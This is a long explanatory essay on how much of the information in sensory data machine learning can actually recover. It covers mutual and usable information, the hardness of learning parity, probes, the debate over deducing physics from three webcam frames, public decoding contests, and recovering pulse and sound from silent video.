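# Whether machine learning can recover the information present in sensory data

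## What it means for data to contain information that a computer can extract

Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. When people discuss what such programs will be able to do, they often argue that if a video, photograph or sound recording contains a fact about the world, a computer can extract it. This reasoning holds only in some cases, and much depends on what "contains" means.

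On the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, data scientist Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen doubted that the data for very general AI systems would be easy to get, and gave the example of an automatic doctor. Patients can photograph themselves and take their own temperature, she said, but a doctor also judges whether a joint moves normally, and nobody collects data on that. Doctors would have to wear motion-tracking gloves during examinations and store the readings with their own interpretations. Another participant replied that human doctors learn this by watching, listening to and touching the joint, and that a capable machine could film and record healthy joints with existing cameras and microphones, or in the worst case send a robot. Hyvärinen granted that general intelligence could make up for missing data sources, but still felt that lack of data was a limit.

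The reply concerns whether sensors can register the signal, while the doubt also concerns the doctor's interpretation of it, which is needed to train a system in the usual way. A thousand films of knees may differ according to the health of the knee, but nothing in the films marks which knees are healthy.

### Five claims in one sentence

The statement "the information is there, so a computer can get it" combines at least five claims. Roughly, each claim builds on the one before it but can be false even when that one is true.

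1. The information is *present*. The recording and the condition of the joint are statistically dependent, so seeing the recording changes the odds that the joint is healthy.
2. The data *determine* the answer (statisticians call such an answer identifiable). Together with stated assumptions, the recording leaves only one possibility. This is a much stronger claim: a camera registers skin, and two different injuries beneath it might produce the same movement.
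3. The answer is *extractable*. Some procedure gets it from the data with a feasible amount of computation, whether or not anyone has found that procedure.
4. A learning system can find such a procedure from the examples and the training objective that are actually available. Hyvärinen's doubt belongs here.
5. The trained system uses the answer in its output. If it does so on new cases, the system has *acquired* the procedure. If the answer sits in the system's internal activations while the output does not reflect it, the answer is *encoded but unused*.

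Cameras and microphones help with the first claim and perhaps with the second. The other three need separate evidence.

### Mutual information

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, puts a number on the first claim. The entropy H(Y) of an unknown quantity Y is the average of log₂(1/P(y)) over its possible values, and it measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after an observer has seen the data X. The difference between them is the mutual information:

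I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The mutual information I(X;Y) between sensory data X and a property Y is zero exactly when the two are independent, so information about Y is present in X when I(X;Y) is greater than zero. When Y takes discrete values, X determines Y if H(Y|X), the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, is zero. Suppose that half of all joints are healthy and that the best possible reading of an X-ray film is right nine times in ten, whatever the true condition. If the film contains no further information about the joint, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. The film does not determine the joint's condition, because about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

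A basic theorem, the data processing inequality, sets a ceiling on what any later treatment of the data can achieve. For every function t,

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

By the data processing inequality, a program that sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate cannot raise the mutual information between the picture and the plate. Any detail it adds comes from assumptions about number plates in general. If the mutual information is zero, the inequality rules out extraction by any program.

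High mutual information does not guarantee that a computer can extract the information, because mutual information ignores limits on computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they may be useless to the interceptor. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler example. If every distinct sentence is assigned its own arbitrary whole number, that number has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as the internal representation computed by BERT, a widely used language model, but only BERT's representation is of much use for predicting the property.

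### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace an observer with unlimited computing power with one that can use only a certain set of models, called the predictive family V. Each model in V takes the data x, or no data, and returns a probability distribution over the possible values of Y. The family must also let the observer ignore the data, which most machine learning models can do by setting some weights to zero.

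The score is the log loss, −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. A model that gave the truth a probability of one half loses 1 bit, one that gave it a quarter loses 2 bits, and a model that was certain and right loses nothing. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected log loss that any model in V can reach when it receives X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement that the data bring:

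I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, I_V equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, it can be far lower, and processing X can increase it, which violates the data processing inequality. Let X be a message encrypted with RSA, a common cipher, let Y be the topic of the message, and let V be a class of ordinary language-processing models. No model in V predicts the topic appreciably better with the encrypted text than without it, so I_V(X→Y) is close to zero. After a procedure t decrypts the message, the same models can predict the topic, and I_V(t(X)→Y) is well above zero. In this sense, computation has created usable information by doing work that no model in V could do, although it has added no fact about the world and has not increased the mutual information.

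The measure also depends on direction, whereas mutual information is symmetric. Modern cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert. A bounded observer can therefore learn a great deal about the output from the input, but almost nothing about the input from the output. Problems of perception often have a milder form of this asymmetry, since it is usually much easier to compute the picture that a known scene would produce than to infer the scene from a picture.

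Because V can be chosen freely, the same data can hold different amounts of usable information for different observers. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, applied the measure to more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They estimated how much information a language model can extract from a listing's text about whether an AI agent would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, this amount rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little to no change in how much information people got from the listings.

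V-information requires a target Y. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask what a computationally bounded observer could learn from a dataset when no target has been chosen. They divide the data's content into a part the observer cannot predict and a structured part, which they call epiplexity. Epiplexity is roughly the information in the model that describes the data most briefly within the observer's computing budget. Pictures of animals have a lot of structure, but randomly shuffling their pixels leaves almost nothing but noise. The division depends on the observer. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a secret seed into a long string of bits. The seed determines every bit, but if the generator is as secure as cryptographers believe the best ones are, no feasible test can distinguish its output from coin tosses. A bounded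 observer may therefore have no way to find the seed, even if the string determines it.

### A worked example with two bits

The gap between mutual and usable information is extreme in ciphers, but it also appears with two coin tosses. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, let X be the pair (X₁, X₂), and let Y be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. Y is itself a fair bit, so H(Y) is 1. The two bits together determine Y, so H(Y|X) is 0 and the mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit, the maximum possible. Either bit alone has zero mutual information with Y.

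Let V be the family of logistic models on the raw bits. Such a model computes a score, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and converts it into a probability that Y is 1, with a score of zero giving one half. The scores of the two inputs for which Y is 1, (0,1) and (1,0), add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, and so do the scores of the two for which Y is 0, (0,0) and (1,1). Any change to the weights that raises the total score of the first pair therefore raises that of the second pair equally. Because the log loss is a convex function of the score, the loss is lowest when all four scores are zero and the model predicts one half for every input. Its loss is then 1 bit with or without the data, so I_V(X→Y) = 0.

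If the model also receives the product x₁x₂ as a third input, the exclusive or is a weighted sum of its inputs, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. As the model scales its weights up, its loss falls towards zero, so the usable information rises from 0 to the maximum of 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after, because the product is a function of two numbers the model already had.

### Parity, and the difference between extractable and learned

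Here a person supplied the missing feature. A larger version of the same puzzle gives a fairly clear answer to whether a learning system would have found it. Each string has n random bits, and its label is 1 if the number of ones in a hidden subset of positions is odd, and 0 otherwise. Learning theorists call such a function a parity, and XOR is the parity of two bits. The learner receives labeled strings and must work out the subset.

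If the labels are correct, school algebra can find the hidden subset. Let s₁ to sₙ be unknowns, each 1 if its position belongs to the subset and 0 if not. Each labelled string then gives a linear equation modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. With three positions, the string 001 with label 1 gives s₃ = 1. The string 011 with label 0 gives s₂ + s₃ = 0, so s₂ = 1. The string 110 with label 1 gives s₁ + s₂ = 1, so s₁ = 0, and the hidden subset consists of positions 2 and 3. This method, Gaussian elimination, needs n independent equations. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that the number of random strings required is only proportional to n. With n + 10 random strings, the chance that a second subset also fits every label is below one in a thousand. For 30 positions there are about a billion possible subsets, but 40 examples almost always determine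 the right one, and a computer can find it in some tens of thousands of elementary steps.

Neural networks instead learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would change the error, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) tested this method on randomly chosen parities, using a network with one hidden layer ten times as wide as the input. Such a network can compute any of the parities if it has the right weights. But its accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the strings grew longer, and at around 30 bits it did no better than guessing in any reasonable time.

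Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain this by analyzing the gradient. There are 2ⁿ parities on n-bit strings, and any two different ones agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. They prove that the part of the gradient that depends on which parity is correct has a variance of at most G²/2ⁿ, where G reflects how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. At 30 bits, 2ⁿ is about a billion, so each training step goes in almost the same direction whichever subset of bits produced the labels. The bound applies to any architecture, including deeper or wider networks.

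That argument covers a parity drawn at random, but it doesn't explain why networks also struggle with one particular parity, such as the parity of all the bits. Shoshani and Shamir prove that when a network with one hidden layer of standard units starts from random Gaussian weights and is trained by gradient descent with a little noise, any real progress on such a parity takes a number of steps exponential in the size of the subset. A network with only one more unit than the subset has positions can compute the function exactly, so the failure is in the training. At ordinary settings, the theorem's constants require subsets of several hundred positions or more, so the experiment at 30 bits is still better evidence for networks of everyday size.

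There are exceptions, which limit what we can conclude about neural networks in general. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, show that training a network on one example at a time can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn, including parities. Their network starts from weights specially built to make training imitate that algorithm, so the result shows that such learning is possible more than it offers a practical method. By contrast, noisy gradient descent over the full distribution of examples can efficiently learn random parities of k bits only if k stays fixed as the input length n grows. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) reviews and extends results in which ordinary training learns parities because the input strings have structure instead of being uniformly random. Images and sounds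 are also highly structured, so parity on random bits is best read as a worst case.

Elimination works poorly when some labels are wrong, because it adds equations together and the errors add up too. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, then according to *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* the sum of s labels is wrong with probability 1/2 − (1/2)^(s+1). For ten labels that is 49.95%, practically a coin toss. A number of examples proportional to n is still enough to determine the true subset, because the true subset disagrees with a quarter of the labels while every other subset disagrees with about half. But finding that subset is hard, and the paper's algorithm takes 2^(O(n/log n)) time, which is only a little better than trying every subset.

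Parity also shows a weakness in how researchers measure usable information. I_V is defined by the best model in V, but researchers estimate it from the loss of a model they have trained, and Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that training a large model is not guaranteed to find the best one. For a parity over many random bits, the usable information is 1 bit for the right family of small networks, but the estimate from gradient training would be about zero. Training therefore gives a lower bound on usable information, and a low estimate may reflect the training method.

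### Labels, objectives and tests

The labels, the training objective and the question make up the *task specification*, which determines which of the many facts in the data a system should extract. A second experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows how much the labels can matter when the images stay the same. Each input was a set of k small black-and-white images, each showing one line sloping up or down. The final label was the parity of the k slopes. One network was trained on that label alone, while another of the same design also received the slope of each line as an intermediate label. The first learned much more slowly, and for larger k it made no progress, even though it was trained for 20,000 steps and the second for only 2,500.

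Labels of that kind require money and expert time. Self-supervised learning avoids them by hiding part of the data and training the system to predict it from the rest, for instance the next frame of a video from the frames before it. This provides an unlimited number of correct answers to train on, but it changes the task. A system could learn to predict videos of moving knees well from the outline of the leg and the rhythm of walking, without ever separating healthy joints from injured ones. Whether it learns to extract the wanted fact depends on how much that fact improves its predictions.

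Even with good labels, many rules fit a finite set of examples. If the rule is known to be the parity of some subset of 30 bits, twenty independent examples leave 2¹⁰, or 1,024, subsets that fit perfectly, and forty examples usually leave one. Without that assumption, a table that lists the forty strings and their labels fits just as well. A learning system's tendency to prefer some fitting rules over others is its *inductive bias*, which may come from the architecture, the starting weights or the training procedure. Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable method, makes such a preference explicit by favouring short programs.

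Several rules can fit the same training data, and testing a system on more data of the same kind cannot distinguish which one it has learned. Suppose that the first two bits are always equal in training and that the true rule is the XOR of bits 2 and 3. A system that computes the XOR of bits 1 and 3 will make no errors until it is given a string whose first two bits differ. Tests on such strings are called *out of distribution* because the strings lie outside the range that the training data covered. These tests are the usual way to expose a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in training but is not the feature the designers had in mind. Training on rich data does not guarantee that a system will pass them. Finzi and colleagues report that their measure of structure correlates with out-of-distribution performance, but they caution that it does not indicate whether the structure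 a model has learned is relevant to any particular task.

### What a probe can show

Researchers can also examine a trained network with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the network's internal activations. Hewitt and colleagues point out that probing amounts to estimating usable information, with the activations as X and the permitted probes as V. The result therefore depends on the choice of probe. In the XOR example, the two raw bits determine the answer, but a linear probe on them finds no usable information. Adding a hidden layer lets the probe compute the XOR itself and recover the answer in full.

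The result also depends on the baseline used for comparison. In ELMo, an early language model with two context-sensitive layers, the usual method takes what a probe can extract from a layer and subtracts what it can extract from the word alone, before any context. By that method, the first layer held 0.20 bits about a word's part of speech and the second held 0.16, an apparent loss of 0.04 bits. Hewitt and colleagues instead gave the probe the word and the layer together and counted only what the layer added. This gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, a drop of 0.02, so about half of the apparent loss concerned information already available from the word itself.

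A successful probe shows that a property is accessible in the activations, but not that the network uses it, because researchers train the probe separately and the network's output may depend on other things. For example, a network's hidden layer might carry x₁, x₂ and their product, while its output copies x₁. A linear probe on the hidden layer would recover the XOR perfectly, but the network would give the same answers without the product. To show that the network uses a property, a researcher has to change the part of the activations that carries it, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output changes.

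## A thought experiment: physics from three frames of a falling apple

In the parity experiments, networks failed to find an answer that the data determined. A well-known thought experiment considers the opposite case, a perfect reasoner with very little data. It comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story and argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI.

In the story, stars begin to flicker between bright and dim, sending one bit per second. The bits form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each, about 4.2 million bits, and a new grid arrives every ten years. Earth has many people as capable as Einstein, and they spend a decade on each grid. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, they show gifted students the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. They conclude that the grids are projections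 of objects in a five-dimensional space. They learn about accelerations from the third grid, and by the fifth, new grids look almost exactly as they expect.

Yudkowsky then imagines an ideal reasoner connected to a webcam. He claims that by the third frame of a falling apple, it would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He concedes that relativity might rank below Newtonian mechanics at that point. He also says the reasoner might guess relativity from the first frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

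### The one-bit limit

Yudkowsky was answering people who say there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of sensory data. He agrees, but thinks the limit is far above anything humans have achieved. He says the limit is that one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

To see why, suppose that every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 have a total probability of p. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates the other hypotheses, whose total probability is 1 − p. A 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates the hypotheses that predicted a 1. On average, a bit therefore eliminates 2p(1 − p) of the probability, which reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. A single surprising bit can eliminate much more. If p is 0.99, a 0 eliminates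 99% of the probability, but it arrives only one time in a hundred.

By this measure, a webcam supplies a lot of information. An uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels has about 7.4 million bits, and twenty bits are enough to label a million hypotheses. But Yudkowsky adds two qualifications that both matter for the apple. A redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

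### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard of perfect reasoning is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the data arise. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight. No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than one. As data arrive, the method discards every program whose output disagrees with them. It predicts the next bit by adding up the weights of the remaining programs.

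Suppose that only three programs fit the data so far, with lengths of 10, 12 and 15 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 32 to 8 to 1. If the shortest program predicts a 0 and the other two predict a 1, the method gives the 0 a probability of 32/41, or 78%. If the next bit is a 1, the shortest program is ruled out and the 12-bit program has 8/9 of the remaining weight.

Nobody can carry out this procedure, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can determine whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. Yudkowsky uses it only as an upper bound. It concerns what the data determine given unlimited computation, and leaves open whether the answer is extractable in the sense introduced above.

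One participant in a later debate guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte of code, or about 8,000 bits. If relativity is 8,000 bits longer than a rival theory, the weights put it at an initial disadvantage of 2^8,000 to 1, and it needs 8,000 bits of evidence to catch up. Real pixels are noisy, so a theory gives each possible value a probability. The evidence for one theory over another, in bits, is log₂ of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what the camera recorded. Relativity would therefore catch up if it gave the observed value of each of 8,000 pixels twice the probability that its rival did, and 8,000 pixels is less than 3% of a single frame.

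But if both theories assign the same probability to every pixel, the frames provide no evidence for one over the other, and the ratio of their probabilities stays at 2^8,000 to 1 no matter how many frames there are.

This also shows that "under consideration" is ambiguous. Solomonoff induction gives every computable theory some weight before it sees any frames, so in one sense relativity is under consideration from the start and the frames contribute nothing. For the claim to be about sensory data, the frames must increase relativity's weight relative to other theories.

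### What the frames can settle

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed reply. Titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the reasoner would deduce the theories, not just produce the equations, which a monkey at a typewriter could also do. On this reading, the reasoner would rank Newtonian gravity near the top of its hypotheses after three frames, and would consider relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. The claim about relativity is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, but most of the objections also apply to his weaker claim.

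titotal grants the reasoner quite a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its centre shift more than those near its edge, some vanish on one side, and new ones appear on the other. This suggests a solid object in three dimensions, projected onto a flat image. With a third frame, the reasoner can see that motion need not be uniform.

The third frame is also the first that allows it to measure acceleration. If the apple's height in successive frames is y₁, y₂ and y₃, the acceleration is y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁, in pixels per frame squared. For a webcam that takes 30 frames a second, with each pixel covering a millimetre of the scene, this is about 11 pixels per frame squared. Locating the apple to the nearest pixel would give the acceleration to within about a fifth. A fourth frame would allow the first check that the acceleration is constant. After that, as titotal points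 out, returns diminish fast, because each frame is largely predictable from the ones before, so frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. The number of pixels is a poor measure of useful information for the same reason, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records almost nothing of use.

A constant acceleration does not by itself establish Newton's law that all masses attract each other. titotal considers a video of two apples that accelerate downward together without visibly approaching each other. For an observer who has never heard of the Earth, this is evidence against the law. The apples do attract each other, but too weakly to see. Two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Dividing by the mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, so each apple moves about 1.3 nanometres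 in ten seconds. titotal mistakenly gives the acceleration the same numerical value as the force, and so estimates that the apples move about a tenth of a nanometre and take five days to collide, whereas two point masses would meet in about 30 hours. Correcting this does not affect the argument, because the movement is still around a millionth of a pixel, and titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the force between the two apples.

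More video would not necessarily help, since the air between two apples might draw them together in a way that looks just like gravity. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a ball of about 160 kg, a torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal argues more generally that such a discovery depends on deliberately isolating one variable.

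Many simpler theories fit the frames. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's theory requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. The frames also cannot show that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because it increases by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall towards the Earth. The orbits of planets at different distances from the Sun can show this, and researchers have trained networks on them.

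Relativity is even harder to detect. At the Earth's surface, it changes Newton's prediction for the acceleration by less than one part in a billion. In the three frames above, that is less than a hundred-millionth of a pixel, so the two theories predict very nearly the same pixels for the apple's motion. The reasoner also has to estimate the strength of gravity from these frames, so it would absorb even this difference into its estimate. The evidence for relativity came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) a century more than Newtonian theory predicts, though titotal gives 38, and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds.

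titotal's last argument is a trick. The reply opens with a picture of an apple and a picture of grass and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence might deduce relativity from them. Later it reveals that both are computer graphics, made by software that includes neither theory of gravity. This shows that a convincing picture of an apple does not require relativity to be true in the scene. It does not show that a real photograph contains no evidence about physics, and Yudkowsky's example was a real webcam. Several commenters argued that even a rendered apple is evidence about the universe of whoever made it, because not every set of physical laws would produce beings who make pictures of fruit. With unlimited computation this is a fair point, and Yudkowsky himself imagines simulating all possible universes with simple physics. But it relies on tiny correlations that no one knows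 how to exploit.

### Simplicity and the cost of a camera

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, objected to the assumption that the reasoner would favor Newton's theory by default. Even if the reasoner had observed that masses attract with a force close to Gm₁m₂/r², that would fit Newton's theory and general relativity equally well, so the choice would depend on which is simpler. Newton's law looks simpler to people who grew up with flat space, but a mind that knew the mathematics of curved spaces equally well might find relativity about as short, or shorter. Byrnes also distinguished the length of a law from the work of computing its consequences, for which titotal had preferred the Newtonian version. Solomonoff induction doesn't penalize running time, but it does penalize any code needed to turn an equation into pixel values.

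titotal conceded that relativity was the natural theory for Einstein, who already had Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism and evidence that the speed of light is constant. A reasoner with three pictures has neither. Byrnes, for his part, said that he was not defending the three-frame claim. If he is right about simplicity, relativity could rank high after three frames, but it would owe its lead over Newton's theory to its short description. The apple would have contributed almost nothing to the choice between them.

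Another commenter raised a difficulty for both theories. Besides the laws of physics, a program that outputs pixels has to specify that there is a camera, that the camera is on a planet of a certain size, that the planet has apples, and how light from an apple becomes numbers in a file. The commenter expected these bridge rules to take far more bits than the laws. Solomonoff induction would then give more weight to programs with stranger physics but shorter bridge rules.

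One reply was that a megabyte might be enough for the bridge rules, and that images contain megabytes of data. But the relevant figure is the compressed size of the images. Suppose that ordinary compression reduces the three frames to 100 kilobytes, including the code that unpacks them. A program that simply prints the frames is then about 800,000 bits long, while a physical theory with a megabyte of bridge rules is more than 8 million bits long. The theory cannot make up for its extra length by fitting these frames better, because the printing program already reproduces them perfectly. With a longer recording, the theory could become the shorter of the two, because the printing program grows with every frame while the theory needs its bridge rules only once. This is a reason to expect more from large collections of video, such as those on which researchers train models of moving objects,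 than from three frames.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, accepts for the sake of argument that three frames might contain enough information to discover gravity, but denies that any superintelligence could do it. The essay argues that every inference builds on earlier ones, so a system that starts with no knowledge has to go through some minimum number of steps. A system that skips steps must have had the missing knowledge built in, and that knowledge had to come from somewhere. The essay compares this with finding the shortest route through a few hundred cities, where the map determines the answer but trying every route would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since specialised programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities. The essay itself calls the comparison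 somewhat inexact, and admits that getting from apples to gravity might take only a few steps. It does establish that it is strange to assume a reasoner with no knowledge and unlimited skill, because skill in every known system consists largely of stored knowledge.

### The decoding contests

In June 2022 a member of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, tested whether reasoners with limited computing power could do anything like what the story describes. The member posted an unexplained binary file, supposedly from a friend at NASA, and gave readers two weeks to find a short program that would generate it. Readers worked together and found one in two days.

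One participant noticed that the file made sense as a list of 2,095 numbers in the 64-bit format that ordinary computers use for decimals. Others saw that numbers were often followed immediately by their negatives, and that some were half of an earlier number. The final solution starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5 and works through the list from the front. If the next two numbers, a and b, are both at most 2 in absolute value, it adds ab + 1, a − b and b − a to the end of the list. Otherwise it adds a/2 and moves on by one number. About a dozen lines of code reproduced all 16,760 bytes exactly.

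The solvers succeeded in finding a short program behind strange data, but the conditions were favourable. One sceptic had argued beforehand that people could not decode arbitrary binary files. He had excluded trivial encodings from that claim, and was disappointed that the file used a standard encoding. The setter also regretted that choice, and pointed out that the solvers had another advantage because the file contained everything the program had computed, whereas a real observer gets a few measurements from a much larger system.

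A harder puzzle, *Challenge*, soon followed. Its generating program was about as long and complex as the first one, so Solomonoff induction would give the two similar weights. But this program took nearly ten minutes to run, and its output was not made up of simple functions of earlier numbers that people could easily recognise. The puzzle's author expected to be "shocked" if anyone solved it, and as of May 2024 nobody had posted a solution there. Running time alone rules out a blind search. At ten minutes per candidate, one computer can test about 53,000 programs a year. Even if a faster programming language made each test a hundred times faster, as the puzzle's author suggested it could, the computer could not test every 23-bit program in a year. In the first contest, people could avoid a blind search because each partial discovery was visible in the numbers and led to the next.

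The sceptic's third contest, *Eavesdropping on Aliens*, used a photograph disguised as raw data from an alien sensor. Each pixel recorded only one colour, as in many digital cameras, and was stored as a 24-bit value with random noise added. The sceptic split each value into four pieces and attached a check bit to each. One solver worked out that the data came in groups of seven bits, opened them in an image editor as shades of grey, and found a recognisable structure by keeping every fourth group. After further work, the solver recovered a colour picture of a bismuth crystal, which turned out to be a stock photograph.

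The sceptic admitted that the hard part was over once a picture was visible. It was visible to someone who already knew what pictures look like and how cameras record colour, so the contest is weak evidence about a reasoner without that knowledge. The contest also shows roughly how much of a sensor file concerns the object in front of the sensor. The solver calculated that the noise alone needed about 465,000 bytes, while the best compressed version of the data took about 712,000. None of the compression methods modelled the crystal or the light falling on it.

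### Structure without meaning

A decoder can often recover the layout of a message because the wrong layout looks random. In 1974 astronomers at the Arecibo radio telescope sent a picture of 1,679 bits into space. According to Science News, the picture appears only when the bits are arranged in rows of 23. The designers chose the prime numbers 23 and 73 as a clue. Since 1,679 has no other factors except 1 and itself, there are few rectangles to try. Without such a clue, a decoder can look for the row length that makes neighbouring pixels most alike. Hector Zenil has also developed a method for finding the number and size of an unknown message's dimensions. But a picture and its mirror image have the same differences between neighbouring pixels, so comparing neighbours can't show which one the sender meant.

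The sceptic's main example was a megabyte of telemetry, the stream of readings that a machine sends about itself. Such a file compresses well, and an analyst might discover that four particular bytes in each twenty-byte record change only slightly from one record to the next. A compressor can exploit this structure without anyone knowing what the bytes measure. The four bytes could be one number or two readings from a pair of redundant sensors. A pressure could be recorded in kilopascals, in pounds per square inch, or as a raw voltage count that requires a calibration table kept somewhere else.

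Some of these questions are easier than the sceptic suggested. When a reading changes slowly, its leading digits change least, which usually reveals the order of the bytes. Units are harder, because the same bytes could represent one pressure in kilopascals or a different pressure in pounds per square inch. Only a known relation to something else in the file could settle which is right. The file determines the pattern but not what the pattern refers to, and more recordings of the same kind may not change that.

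In May 2023, as part of an art project, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars sent a simulated alien message to Earth. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), a community of 5,000 volunteers took ten days to extract the message from the raw radio signal. A father and daughter, Ken and Keli Chaffin, needed about a year to decode it as an image of five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, even though the message came from other humans and they already knew what amino acids were. The announcement, which Slashdot's *'Alien' Signal Decoded* reproduces, says that the message's interpretation "remains open".

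Engineers decoding an unknown file format seldom rely on the file alone. As the sceptic described, they get the program or device that writes it, enter a known date or photograph a plain white wall, and see which bytes change. They can then alter one input at a time until only one interpretation of the bytes fits.

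## Pulse and sound recovered from silent video

The solvers of those puzzles had to guess how the data arose. Researchers who already know the physics can do much better, and have recovered signals from video that are invisible to viewers. Ordinary video of a face contains the person's pulse, and very fast video of a bag of chips can contain the words spoken next to it. The early programs that recovered these signals did not learn from labelled examples, because people had already worked out what to look for.

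### The sampling limit

A camera that takes f frames a second can capture variation only up to f/2 cycles a second, or hertz (Hz). At 30 frames a second, the limit is 15 Hz. A heart that beats 60 to 180 times a minute produces a signal of 1 to 3 Hz, well within the limit, but a voice has a pitch of 100 Hz or more. An object vibrating at 100 Hz completes three and a third cycles between frames, so the frames show a slower wave of 10 Hz. At 110 Hz it completes three and two thirds, which also appears as a wave of 10 Hz, so the two tones can't be told apart from the frames.

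The highest frequency a program can recover depends on how many frames it receives each second. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images or video) that receives one frame a second can recover frequencies only up to half a hertz, which is too low even for a pulse.

In *The Visual Microphone*, Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014) recovered sound mostly from high-speed video, but they also recovered some from ordinary camera video. Most phone cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the picture one after another, so each row records the object at a slightly different moment. With 1,080 rows and 30 frames a second, this gives up to 32,400 samples a second, enough in principle for sounds up to about 16,000 Hz.

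In practice the limit is lower. Davis and colleagues filmed a candy wrapper near a loudspeaker at 60 frames a second, with each row of the picture captured 16 microseconds after the last. The effective rate was 61,920 samples a second, but the camera recorded nothing for 5 milliseconds between frames, so 30% of the samples were missing and the program had to interpolate them. Each row was also exposed for 1/2,000 of a second, which blurred away vibrations above about 2,000 Hz. The method recovered part of the speech, though conditions were favourable because the wrapper moved sideways across the picture. Davis and colleagues say they have not studied old silent films carefully, but do not believe that 12 to 26 poor-quality frames a second hold enough information for their technique.

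### The visual microphone

Sound is a fluctuation in air pressure that pushes on every surface it reaches. Davis and colleagues measured how ten household objects responded to sound and found that most moved in proportion to the sound pressure, by less than a thousandth of a millimetre even when the sound was loud. In the video, these movements were between 0.002 and 0.029 of a pixel.

A movement of 0.005 pixels still changes the picture. At the edge between a dark area and one 200 brightness levels lighter, it changes the boundary pixel by one level. Sensor noise can easily hide a change that small, so the method has to combine many pixels.

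The program first applies filters that respond to light and dark stripes of a particular size and direction. At each point (x, y), a filter gives an amplitude A, which measures how strong the stripes are, and a phase φ, which measures where they lie. When the surface shifts slightly, the phase changes in proportion. The program compares each frame with a reference frame t₀ and adds up the changes over the whole picture:

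Φ(t) = Σ A(x,y)² × [φ(x,y,t) − φ(x,y,t₀)]

The squared amplitude gives more weight to textured areas, which helps because the phase of a blank area is mostly noise. The program repeats this for several stripe sizes and directions, shifts the resulting signals in time so they reinforce each other, and adds them. Finally, it filters out low-frequency noise and applies standard methods for cleaning up speech.

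In simulations, the signal-to-noise ratio was roughly proportional to D√n/σ, where D is the movement in pixels, n is the number of pixels that cover the object and σ is the noise in each pixel. The √n factor is the usual gain from averaging independent errors. In a picture of 700 by 700 pixels, n is at most 490,000, so averaging can improve the ratio by a factor of up to 700.

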